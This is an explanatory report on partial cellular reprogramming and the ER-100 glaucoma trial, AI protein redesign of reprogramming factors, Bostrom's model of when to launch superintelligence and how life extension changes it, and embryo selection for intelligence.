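Partial reprogramming means switching on the factors for a limited time, so that an old cell regains youthful features but keeps its type. Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, then at the Salk Institute in California, tried this about ten years ago in mice with progeria, a disease that resembles premature ageing. He used doxycycline, a common antibiotic, to control when the factors were active. Max (2026), in *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*, reports that the treated mice lived 30% longer on average than untreated ones. Normal mice might gain much less, since progeria isn't the same as ordinary ageing.

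Sinclair's lab later left out MYC, which drives cell growth and can cause cancer. This makes the treatment safer. The other three factors can still make cells pluripotent, though much less efficiently, as Paul Knoepfler, a stem-cell biologist at the University of California, Davis, explains in *FDA OKs risky, pioneering OSK rejuvenation trial with Sinclair’s ER-100*. The time limit therefore matters as much as the choice of factors. Too little exposure does nothing, too much could erase the cell's identity, and nobody yet knows the safe range for a human eye.

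### Is ageing lost information?

When Life Biosciences (2026) announced the first dose, Sinclair said that ageing comes largely from "the loss of epigenetic information, not irreversible damage". He thinks DNA stays mostly intact, but epigenetic marks drift until cells use the wrong genes. For a reset to work, the cell must keep some record of its youthful pattern. Sinclair calls this record the "observer", and his lab is still looking for it.

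His team published its main test in *Loss of epigenetic information as a cause of mammalian aging* (2023). They engineered mice to produce an enzyme that cuts DNA at 20 places, 19 of them outside genes (Schaffer, Beerman and colleagues, 2023, *Frontiers in aging special issue*). The cells repaired the cuts without changing the DNA sequence, but the mice still showed signs of faster ageing in body and mind. The three factors reversed some of the changes. Since the sequence was intact, the team concluded that disturbed epigenetic marks had aged the mice.

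The biologists Timmons and Brenner (2024) reply in *The information theory of aging has not been tested*. The main objection, according to a critique reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, is that the enzyme is toxic. Sinclair had already published two papers in which the enzyme killed the targeted cells within a month, and the 2023 paper cited neither. His team also reported nothing about the mice during the period when those cells would have died. A mouse might look old simply because it has lost many of its cells. The team's *Erratum* (2024) added details of the design and missing citations to earlier papers.

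The hypothesis is unproven, but the objection doesn't refute it. Even if the hypothesis is partly right, resetting the marks can't repair a mutated gene or bring back a dead cell. Yamanaka told Max that ageing also involves damaged DNA, mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) and the surrounding tissue, so he expects future treatments to combine several approaches.

ER-100 could work even if Sinclair is wrong about ageing, because the factors might simply help injured nerve cells recover. Success against glaucoma would therefore be only weak evidence for his theory.

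### The evidence from mice and monkeys

Yuancheng Lu, Sinclair and colleagues published the mouse work behind ER-100 in *Reprogramming to recover youthful epigenetic information and restore vision* (2020). They targeted retinal ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve and don't normally regrow in adults. A modified virus carried the three genes into the eyes of mice with a crushed optic nerve, mice with a form of glaucoma caused by raised eye pressure, and old mice.

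After the crush injury, about twice as many ganglion cells survived in treated mice as in untreated mice, and some fibres grew back. In the glaucoma mice, four weeks of treatment restored about half of the lost sharpness of vision. The researchers judged this by whether the mice turned their heads to follow moving stripes. Year-old mice also saw better after treatment, but 18-month-old mice did not, perhaps because their corneas had clouded.

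The review *Reprogramming* reports that blocking the enzymes that remove methyl groups prevented any recovery, which suggests that changing the marks was essential. It also reports that the team kept the factors on for more than 15 months without finding tumours. A later study extended this to over 20 months, according to *Organ‐Specific Dedifferentiation and Epigenetic Remodeling in In Vivo Reprogramming*. Twenty months is most of a mouse's life, but ganglion cells don't divide, so they are among the cells least likely to form a tumour.

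The monkey evidence is harder to judge because the announcement from Life Biosciences (2024) gave neither the number of animals nor the size of the effect. The company tested ER-100 in monkeys against an injury resembling NAION (non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy), in which a sudden loss of blood flow damages the optic nerve. Treated monkeys lost fewer nerve fibres and kept more of the retina's electrical response to patterns, whether they received ER-100 before or after the injury.

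The company's chief executive, Jerry McLaughlin, went further, saying that the treatment restored the monkeys' vision to that of a healthy animal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As billionaires chase immortality, this startup cofounded by a Harvard genetics professor*). But according to Life Biosciences' *Pipeline* page, the company did not give monkeys the behavioural vision test it used in rodents. The retina's electrical response shows that ganglion cells are working, but not what the animal sees. The monkey results were still unpublished in August 2026, so outside scientists could not check them.

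### One injection and 56 days of antibiotics

Life Biosciences plans to treat up to 18 people aged 40 to 85 in the trial, registered as *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma* (NCT07290244). Twelve will have open-angle glaucoma, which slowly destroys the optic nerve, and six will have non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy (NAION) that began no more than 14 days earlier.

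Each patient gets one injection, into one eye, of a virus that carries the genes and can't cause disease. The patient then takes doxycycline for 56 days to switch the genes on, and they switch off when the patient stops taking it. Steroid tablets limit inflammation. Doctors treat one patient first at each dose, then wait 28 days for an independent safety board to review the results before giving that dose to two more. They will follow all patients for up to five years.

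A fuller copy of the entry, Syfrah's *NCT07290244* (2025), lists 22 primary outcomes, all concerning safety. None measures how old the cells are. The company expects the main results in May 2027 and the last follow-up in March 2032.

The first patient, a man in his early 70s, received the injection in April 2026 in Glendale, California. He had lived with glaucoma for decades and could see only about half of what was in front of him. Life Biosciences announced the treatment on 9 June.

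On 8 October Life Biosciences (2026) released results for the first three patients, who all had glaucoma and received the lower dose. None had a serious adverse event in the 56 days. The company attributed milder adverse events to the injection procedure, the steroids or existing conditions. In two patients, at least 28% of the points in a visual-field test improved by more than 4 decibels. The safety board recommended tripling the dose for the next group.

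### What three patients can show

The safety result rules out only very high rates of serious harm. If a treatment seriously harmed 63% of patients, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no serious harm in the first three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Eighteen patients without serious harm would lower the upper limit on that rate from 63% to about 15%. Even then, 56 days is too short to detect most cancers.

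The visual-field result is encouraging but ambiguous. In the test, patients stare at a fixed point and press a button when they see a flash of light. The machine estimates the faintest flash they can see at each of 54 places, and 28% of those places is about 15. An improvement of 4 decibels means a patient can see a light about two and a half times fainter than before.

These readings vary widely between visits, especially in badly damaged parts of the field. If each reading has a standard deviation of 5 decibels, which is realistic there, about 29% of points will rise by more than 4 decibels by chance, and about as many will fall by more than 4. Healthier areas vary less, so chance may not explain the whole result. But the company did not say how many points got worse. It also left out the average change across the field, which is the measure listed for this test in the registry entry.

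Everyone also knew who had been treated. A hopeful patient may press the button more readily, and people often improve with practice. The announcement gives no results for the untreated eye, which would make a useful comparison because the patient practises with both eyes and the doxycycline and steroid tablets reach both.

James Tsai, a glaucoma specialist who was not involved in the trial, called the result exciting but very early. In Newsbeast's *Εμμονή με την αιώνια νεότητα για τους δισεκατομμυριούχους της Σίλικον Βάλεϊ*, he suggested that ER-100 may have improved signals from surviving cells without regrowing tissue. That would still help patients, though perhaps not for long. Spalding's *World First Trial To "Reprogram" Broken Cells In Glaucoma Begins In Humans* quotes Knoepfler's warning that the therapy doesn't lower eye pressure, so the disease could go on damaging the cells.

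No one has shown that the cells became younger either, despite headlines such as *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026). Doctors can't safely remove part of a living patient's retina to examine it. The molecular biologist Koraljka Gall Trošelj explains in Lider's *Reprogramiranje stanica* that researchers can look in the eye's fluid for genetic messages from the three factors. Finding them would show that the genes are active, but not what they have done to the cells.

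DeepTech's *返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) suggests watching whether the gains last after patients stop taking doxycycline, and whether their overall visual field and eye-chart scores also improve. A convincing test of benefit would need a larger trial that randomly assigned patients to ER-100 or a sham injection.

### An AI model redesigns two of the factors

AI appears to have played no part in developing ER-100. Sinclair's lab published the three-factor treatment in 2020, and the company developing it attributes its development to laboratory and animal work. AI's role in the field became more visible in August 2025, when OpenAI published *Accelerating life sciences research*. OpenAI had worked with Retro Biosciences, a longevity start-up in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, has invested.

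They built GPT-4b micro from a scaled-down version of OpenAI's general model GPT-4o and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences. Retro's scientists used it to look for better versions of SOX2 and KLF4. The two proteins are 317 and 513 amino acids long and have around 10^1000 possible variants, so a laboratory can test only a tiny fraction. Earlier researchers had usually changed a few amino acids at a time. The model's versions of SOX2 differed from the natural protein by more than 100 amino acids on average.

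| Test in human cells | Redesigned factors | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SOX2 designs that beat the natural protein | Over 30% | Typically under 10% in conventional screens |
| KLF4 designs that beat the best mixtures from the SOX2 round | 14, or nearly 50% | 1 of 19 in an earlier expert-guided attempt at improving KLF4 |
| Markers of pluripotency, using the new designs | More than 50 times higher | Natural factors |

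In another test, the team delivered the redesigned factors to cells from three donors over 50. More than 30% of the cells showed markers of pluripotency within a week. With the natural factors, fewer than 0.1% of cells typically convert, and the process can take three weeks or more. The improvement is large, though the figures aren't directly comparable because a cell can show early markers without converting fully.

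All these tests measured progress towards full reprogramming, which a treatment inside the body has to avoid. More powerful factors might restore a cell's youthful features sooner or erase its identity sooner. The mixtures also included MYC, which ER-100 leaves out. Their most immediate use is making stem cells in a laboratory.

One experiment came closer to rejuvenation. The team damaged the DNA of skin cells with a chemotherapy drug, then reprogrammed the cells. Those with the redesigned factors showed fewer signs of broken DNA than those with the natural ones. For one variant the p-value was 0.04, so if the variants were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 25 experiments. This is weak evidence when a team tests several variants.

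The project has not yet produced a treatment for patients. In October 2026 Euro.cz's *Na delší život! Miliardáři ze Silicon Valley sází na buněčné přeprogramování* listed Retro, Altos Labs and NewLimit among the companies still working towards their first human trials of reprogramming. NewLimit plans to test a treatment for liver cells in 2027. Altos, where Belmonte now works, uses AI to identify from microscope images which treatments have best reversed damage in skin cells. Sinclair told Max that his lab had used AI to search about eight billion compounds for the observer.

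### From one eye to a longer life

Restoring sight in one eye would not noticeably change anyone's chance of dying. The most direct evidence that the three factors could lengthen life comes from Carolina Cano Macip and colleagues' *Gene therapy-mediated partial reprogramming extends lifespan and reverses age-related changes in aged mice* (2024). They treated mice throughout the body at 124 weeks, which is very old for a mouse. The median treated mouse lived another 18.5 weeks, compared with about 9 for untreated mice. That is a 109% increase in remaining life, but only about a 7% increase in total lifespan. The study came from a company developing the treatment, and other groups need to repeat it.

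Delivery is the most obvious obstacle in people. The eye is small and enclosed, and its immune reactions are unusually mild. Gene therapies that reach much of the body use far more virus. A 70-kilogram adult given the same dose per kilogram as Zolgensma, a treatment for infants with a muscle-wasting disease, would need nearly 40,000 times as much virus as the first ER-100 patients received. Several patients have died of liver failure after high-dose gene therapy. The immune system also learns to attack the virus, which makes a second treatment difficult. The ER-100 trial excludes anyone who has had gene therapy with this type of virus.

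Life Biosciences has reported improvements in mice with a fatty liver disease and is developing ways to deliver the factors to other organs. Sinclair hopes to avoid using viruses with SL-100, a mixture of chemicals that people could swallow. He calls it "whole-body rejuvenation", but he was still waiting for a pathology report on the mice when Max visited his lab. Most researchers doubt that one treatment could work in so many organs. Different kinds of cell may also need different amounts of exposure, so a dose that barely affected the heart might be too much for the liver.

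The risk of cancer grows with the number of cells treated. Suppose one treated cell in a billion loses its identity and becomes dangerous. An eye has about a million ganglion cells, so this would happen in about one patient in a thousand. The body has several trillion cells with a nucleus, so treating all of them would leave every patient with thousands of dangerous cells. The immune system would probably destroy many of these, but one surviving cell can be enough to start a tumour. Stopping the antibiotic may not remove the danger. The stem-cell biologist Jeanne Loring told Knoepfler that these switches are "leaky" and never fully turn the genes off.

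Matt Kaeberlein, co-founder of a preventive medicine company, says in Scientific American's *World-first* that the eye is probably a good place to start because side effects there are less likely to be life-threatening. By the same reasoning, an excellent safety record in the eye would be little evidence of safety in the liver or the gut.

Researchers would also need a biomarker of ageing to judge success early. The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from methyl groups on the DNA. The first widely used clock, published by Steve Horvath in 2013, combined readings from 353 sites and was typically accurate to within four years. Newer clocks also predict death and disease. *Emerging role of epigenetic mechanisms in glaucoma and their translational potential* reports that people whose epigenetic age is higher than their actual age have 15% higher odds of quickly worsening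 glaucoma.

Clocks are a particularly poor test of reprogramming, though, because the treatment directly changes the marks they measure. It could lower a patient's score without improving their health. Full reprogramming erases the signs of age even in cells from very old people, as *Targeting neuronal epigenomes for brain rejuvenation* notes, but it would be disastrous for a patient. Human clocks are also hard to test in mice. *DNA methylation aging clocks* reports that only 1.6% of the probes on a standard human test match the corresponding sites in common laboratory mice.

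A clock score could replace survival as a trial's outcome measure only if trials of several treatments, including reprogramming, showed that lowering the score reliably predicted fewer deaths. A slower alternative is to track when people fall ill. The proposed TAME trial of metformin, a diabetes drug, would follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for about six years to see whether it delays the first heart attack, stroke, cancer, dementia or death. Its organisers have struggled for years to fund it, partly because metformin is too cheap for a company to profit from.

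American regulators have no established route for approving a drug for ageing itself. They cleared ER-100 for trials in eye disease, and the company's chief scientific officer, quoted in Scientific American, says it is proceeding "one age-related disease at a time". Regulators have gone slightly further with dogs. In 2025 the veterinary branch of the Food and Drug Administration accepted that a drug called LOY-002 had a reasonable expectation of extending the lives of older dogs. To approve an ageing drug for people, regulators would probably want evidence that it reduces disease or deaths, and a much lower rate of side effects than they accept in a treatment for people going blind.

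### How far this depends on alignment

Like AlphaFold, GPT-4b micro hardly needs to be aligned, because a laboratory can test what it suggests. When most of the SOX2 designs failed, the scientists lost some time and materials. Over 30% of the designs worked, which was more than enough to make the model worth using. The tests don't catch everything, since a protein that looks good after ten days might cause cancer after ten years. But natural proteins and human designs carry the same risk, and all of them need long animal studies and trials.

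Misuse is the greater worry, because a model that redesigns medical proteins may also be able to redesign toxins. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins on a computer. The software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many of the results. After an update, it caught about 97% of those most likely to work. Aligning a model with its user's wishes doesn't prevent misuse by a malicious user. Limiting access helps, and OpenAI has not made GPT-4b micro broadly available. Screening DNA orders also helps, because it can stop a dangerous sequence from being made.

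This research neither requires superintelligence nor prevents anyone from building it. A ban on superintelligence would not change the length of ER-100's five-year follow-up, but it could affect the supply of tools, because GPT-4b micro began as a general model. Scientists can build protein models from scratch, but OpenAI started from GPT-4o because of what that model had already learned. If the companies that build the most general models keep producing narrow medical ones too, governments will find it harder to encourage one kind and stop the other.

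Treating the brain might change a patient's values, though better eyesight won't. Neurons may maintain long-term memories partly through epigenetic marks, so a treatment that reset too many of these marks might erase some of what a person knows or cares about. Sinclair says his lab has rejuvenated brain tissue with SL-100. Before anyone tries this in people, researchers would need to show that treated animals keep their old memories as well as form new ones.

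## Bostrom's model: how longer lives change the case for waiting

Treatments like ER-100 may take decades to lengthen anyone's life, and about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. A superintelligence that cured ageing could save many of them, but it might also kill everyone. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) weighs the lives saved against this risk and considers how the balance would change if medicine lengthened lives first. This makes his model useful for assessing what limited life extension could do.

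Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (February 2026) rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and compares it instead to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The patient may die on the operating table, but the risk of dying without the operation adds up day by day. It may still be worth waiting a while for a better surgeon.

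The paper takes a person-affecting stance, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal stance would also count everyone who might live in the future, and Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work. He uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" almost interchangeably because his argument doesn't depend on the exact distinction between them. He also treats the launch as a single event, though he expects it to be more gradual.

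### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at a young adult's level, and the average person lives another 1,400 years. If it fails, everybody dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching now gives a longer life on average than never launching if

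(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The general version uses the yearly mortality hazard and a weight for how good life is:

- *m*₀ is the hazard before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%
- *m*₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%
- *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after launch

If the hazard stays constant, the average remaining life is 1 divided by the hazard. Never launching is therefore worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and launching now is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is worth more if

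*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If life is equally good before and after launch, the threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If life after launch is twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6%.

The threshold is this high because superintelligence adds so many years of life in the model. If it added only 20, perhaps because ageing proved untreatable, people would be comparing 40 years without it to 60 with it. The threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

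Longer lives without superintelligence have much less effect on the threshold. If ordinary medicine added ten years, people would compare 50 years with 1,400, and the threshold would be 96.4%. Even doubling the 40 years would lower it only to 94.3%. Limited life extension therefore barely changes whether launching ever beats never launching, but it has a much larger effect on when to launch.

### When another year of waiting pays

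Suppose safety research is making a launch less dangerous. Let *P* be the probability that launching today would kill everyone, and let *f* be the amount by which a year of research would lower *P*. In the simplest version of the problem, every year of life counts equally, whenever it comes and whether it falls before or after the launch.

Launching today gives an average of (1 − *P*)/*m*₁ more years of life. Waiting a year changes this in three ways:

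- people get to live the year itself, a gain of 1
- a fraction *m*₀ of them die before the launch, a loss of *m*₀ × (1 − *P*)/*m*₁
- the launch is safer for the rest, a gain of about *f*/*m*₁

Waiting pays if the gains exceed the loss. Multiplying everything by *m*₁ and rearranging gives

*f* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

The simplification worked out here follows from the formulas in Bostrom's appendix but does not appear in his tables. It is exact for very short waits and close enough for a wait of one year.

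If *P* is 20%, the right-hand side is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, so the risk has to fall by about 1.9 percentage points a year to justify waiting. If research removes a twentieth of the risk each year, the risk falls by one point in the first year, to 19%, and people should launch now. If medicine halves mortality before launch, the required fall drops to about 0.9 points, so the same research justifies waiting. If mortality falls to *m*₁, any fall in risk justifies waiting, because a launch can no longer lengthen anyone's life.

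The table shows how long to wait if the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a rate Bostrom calls moderate. The first row reproduces his own result for this case.

| Yearly mortality before launch | Fall in risk needed to justify waiting, at 20% risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's figure) | 1.9 points a year | 8 months | 19% |
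| 2% (a fifth lower) | 1.5 points | 2.5 years | 15% |
| 1.25% (half) | 0.9 points | 6.6 years | 10% |
| 0.6% (a quarter) | 0.4 points | 13 years | 5% |
| 0.07% (same as after launch) | Any fall | No limit | Never launch |

Even a fairly small drop in mortality has a large effect here, but it would have none if research removed only 1% of the risk each year. The risk would fall by only 0.2 percentage points in the first year, and launching immediately would still be optimal in the model even with mortality at a quarter of Bostrom's figure. Longer lives reduce the harm from waiting, but waiting is worthwhile only if research lowers the risk fast enough.

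### How many people die in a year of delay

About 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Bostrom's annual hazard of 2.5% would mean more than 200 million deaths a year. He chose it to give the right average remaining life, but a constant hazard gives people the same risk of death every year, while in reality most people die when they are old. His model therefore greatly overestimates how many people would die in the first few years of a delay.

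This matters because the rule for waiting depends on how many people die during the wait. With an annual death rate of 0.75%, a 20% risk needs to fall by only about 0.5 percentage points a year to justify waiting, down from 1.9. If research removed a tenth of the risk each year, the best wait would be about ten years instead of eight months, even after accounting for the ageing of people now alive. On Bostrom's own assumptions about what a launch could achieve, the case for launching soon is weaker than his simplest model suggests.

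The same point makes modest medical progress more valuable. Halving the risk of death at every age would add only about 8 years to a typical life, but it would immediately halve the number of deaths during a delay. A drug that slowed ageing would save few lives in its first decade, even if it eventually added more than 8 years.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. An 87-year-old in a rich country has about a 9% chance of dying within the year, so if launching now carries a 20% risk, they gain from waiting only if that risk falls by about 7 points a year. For a 47-year-old, a fall of 0.15 points a year is enough. Bostrom similarly concludes that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, as should people with miserable lives, who have less to lose. If society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, as many theories of fairness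 recommend, the best date for society as a whole moves earlier.

Bostrom disagrees with the argument that people who reach about 70 have had a full life, so further years add little. That argument would favour the young and a longer wait, but he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

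### Why Bostrom expects medicine to come too late

Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could postpone the best launch date considerably, but he doubts that one will arrive soon enough. New treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world. AI systems just short of AGI could also raise mortality by making it easier to build biological weapons or by provoking a war. He concludes that if mortality changes sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, it is more likely to rise than fall, which is a reason not to wait long.

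People could change their plans before the treatment was available, though. Bostrom says that if they became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk of launching might be minimal. Five years at today's mortality plus 45 years at a tenth of it carry the same risk of death as 9.5 years at today's rate. With his constant hazard, about 21% of people now alive would die during the 50 years, compared with 71% if mortality stayed the same.

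A treatment that only halved mortality after five years would leave about 50% of them dead before the launch. Limited life extension could justify waiting several more years, but a half-century wait is justified only if medicine nearly abolishes ageing.

In Bostrom's fuller model, the pace of safety progress varies over time. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it in their work, so he assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months. The rate then drops to 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. He therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and pausing before its full release, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

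He also assumes that life after launch is twice as good as life before it, that an extra year is worth less to someone who already has many, and that a benefit counts for less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3%, a good year starting a year from now is worth 3% less than one starting today. The table gives the best pause in this model if AGI is available now. "Low mortality" means that medicine has already cut the hazard to 1 in 1,400 without a launch.

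| Risk when AGI becomes available | Ordinary mortality, 3% discount | Low mortality, 3% discount | Low mortality, 1.5% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18 years | 33.8 years |

At a 3% discount rate, longer lives lengthen the pause only modestly unless the risk is high. Discounting explains much of this. With ordinary mortality, each year of delay loses about 2.5% of the benefit to deaths and another 3% to discounting, so more than half of the loss would remain even if hardly anybody died. At a 1.5% discount rate, much less would remain. The lower rate lengthens the pause mainly when lives are also longer. In a simpler version of the model with ordinary mortality, a 50% starting risk and moderate progress, it lengthens the pause only from 6.7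 years to 7.7.

The other reason is the assumed pace of research. Pauses of 1.3 and 6.3 years keep appearing because Bostrom assumes safety progress slows at those points. A risk that starts at 50% falls to about 26% after 1.3 years, but only to 20% after another five. If progress stayed fast, people with long lives would have more reason to wait.

Nobody has measured these rates, and they could depend on what developers do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that is exposed to danger while it learns how to make later development safer. A pause does more good if the laboratory spends a larger share of its effort on safety. But if computing power keeps growing during the pause, the laboratory resumes with more of it and may not return to the path it would otherwise have followed. Bostrom lists the same danger among the ways a pause could backfire.

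### How likely are longer lives without superintelligence?

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that he had hardly examined the chance that ordinary medicine will cut mortality in the next few decades. He models safety progress in eight scenarios and adds uncertain test results, but he only works out what would follow if medicine did cut mortality and never estimates how likely that is. This is a serious omission in a paper about how to save the lives of existing people.

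Another reader pointed out that Bostrom does at least model the possibility. Bostrom replied, without giving numbers, that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline, but that it has been slow so far. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and counted this as another reason for starting any pause as late as possible.

By a rough estimate, the omission doesn't change much in the short run. Suppose there is a 25% chance that mortality will halve almost at once, which is very optimistic because there is little evidence that any treatment slows human ageing. Expected mortality then falls by an eighth, and in the simple model the reduction in risk needed to justify waiting drops from 1.9 points a year to about 1.7. The probability of such a treatment matters more for long delays, because a good chance of drastically lower mortality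 would make a wait of decades reasonable.

### A 97% chance that everyone dies

Bostrom notes that his probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A critic on the forum objected that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then exactly as bad as the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would consider it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity to benefit the rest. Yet a 97% chance of extinction seems even worse to anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild.

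Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and his later models account for this. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. A lottery with a few winners would also leave people with very unequal lives, while the gamble affects everyone alike.

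These replies are reasonable, but they don't remove the problem. In the later models, launching is still often the best choice at a risk of 20%, or about 1.6 billion expected deaths. The allowance for risk aversion is also fairly small. With a starting risk of 50% and moderate progress, it lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. A better average outcome won't satisfy someone who thinks it is wrong to impose a large risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it.

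The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes consent central to his criticism. He thinks developers should get a solid majority of the world's population to agree before launching a superintelligence. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom replied on the forum that one can work out what a choice would mean for people's interests without deciding who should make it. But if people don't much want to live for centuries, the model also gets their interests wrong, and the case for haste loses most of its force.

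### People who don't exist yet

Häggström's other main objection is that the model leaves out future generations, to whom Bostrom gave enormous weight in his earlier work. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but only for relatives who are already alive. He argues that this concern roughly cancels out, since grandparents want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

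Bostrom told his critics that he regards the person-affecting stance as one of several views that deserve some weight, not as the whole truth, and that he wanted to explore its implications. He also thinks that governments care much more about their present citizens than about people who might live in the far future. That may be so, but a government that cares somewhat less about future people is still far from indifferent to extinction.

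Giving future people even a little weight can justify a much longer wait. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's simplest model, corrected an error in his main table, and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% starting risk and moderate progress, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%, and people would still live another 1,008 years on average. If medicine had also halved mortality, giving up 10% of life expectancy would allow a wait of 23 years and bring the risk below 2%.

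A person who cared only about humanity's survival would leave individual deaths out of the calculation and weigh the fall in AI risk against the chance that something else destroyed humanity during the wait. If that chance is 0.1% a year and the AI risk is 20%, waiting is worthwhile as long as the AI risk falls by more than 0.08 percentage points a year. This view still doesn't require perfect safety. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more.

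Longer lives would hardly affect the impersonal calculation, which already favours waiting. They would mainly change the minds of people who want a launch for their own sake or their parents', which would bring the two sides closer together.

### Does limited life extension weaken the case for haste?

A life-extending treatment strengthens the case for waiting roughly in proportion to the number of deaths it prevents during the wait. Halving the death rate would about halve the loss from each year of delay, apart from discounting, and in the simple model the best wait would grow from months to years. The treatment would have to reach most of the world to have this effect. If it halved mortality only in countries that account for a fifth of all deaths, total deaths would fall by a tenth and the best wait would grow much less.

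The effect on what people do could be even smaller. AI companies compete for customers and governments compete for power, and longer lives give neither much reason to slow down. A healthier population might be more willing to support a ban, but officials would still have to enforce it.

Longer lives also don't by themselves make superintelligence safer. A treatment for ageing gives people who would otherwise have died a chance to benefit from a later and safer launch, so it is most valuable if researchers are steadily solving the alignment problem. If they make no progress, people still benefit from the extra years of life, but a later launch will be as dangerous as an earlier one.

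## Raising human intelligence by embryo selection and editing

Some people doubt that anyone alive today is clever enough to solve the alignment problem, however long the world waits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want governments to halt AI and then support the creation of cleverer researchers. The best-studied methods of raising intelligence in this way act on embryos. Parents who use IVF (in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors combine eggs and sperm in a laboratory) can already pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence, for an expected gain of a few IQ points. Much larger gains would need methods that do not yet work in humans.

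### From DNA to a prediction

People's DNA differs at millions of places, and thousands of these differences, called variants, have some small effect on intelligence. To find them, geneticists collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people and check, one place at a time, whether those with a particular variant do better on average. Cornelius Rietveld and colleagues, in *Common genetic variants associated with cognitive performance* (2014), picked out three variants, each worth about 0.3 IQ points per copy. A polygenic score adds up effects like these:

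score = sum over variants of (estimated effect × number of copies, which is 0, 1 or 2)

A polygenic score can reflect upbringing as well as biology. Educated parents tend to give their children both certain variants and a house full of books, so a variant can be associated with high test results without causing them. Comparing siblings avoids this problem, because they share a home and inherit their parents' variants at random.

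Genetic scores predict differences between siblings much less well than differences between unrelated people. Emily Merchant, a historian of science at UC Davis, notes that a leading score for educational attainment accounts for about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* found that about half of the predictive power of scores for intelligence and schooling came from differences between families. A couple's embryos are all siblings, so only the weaker prediction helps in choosing among them.

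### The best of ten embryos

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much a child would gain if the parents implanted the embryo with the highest score instead of one at random:

gain = expected lead of the best of *n* embryos × spread among siblings' embryos × accuracy of the score

The lead is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws exceeds the average. It is 1.54 for ten embryos and rises slowly after that.

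Shulman and Bostrom set the standard deviation of genetic differences in IQ among siblings at 7.5 points, which follows if genes cause half of the variation in IQ. The standard deviation of IQ in the population is 15 points, so the variance is 225, and the genetic half is 112.5. Half of that genetic variance appears among siblings, which leaves 56.25, and its square root is 7.5. The figure is a cautious choice according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on the paper that gives a range of 7 to 11 points for siblings.

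Accuracy is the correlation between the embryos' scores and their true genetic differences. With perfect accuracy, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gains 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. With an accuracy of 0.3, it gains about 3.5 points.

| Embryos | Lead of the best (standard deviations) | Gain, perfect score | Gain, accuracy 0.62 | Gain, accuracy 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
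| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.7 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.1 | 7.3 |

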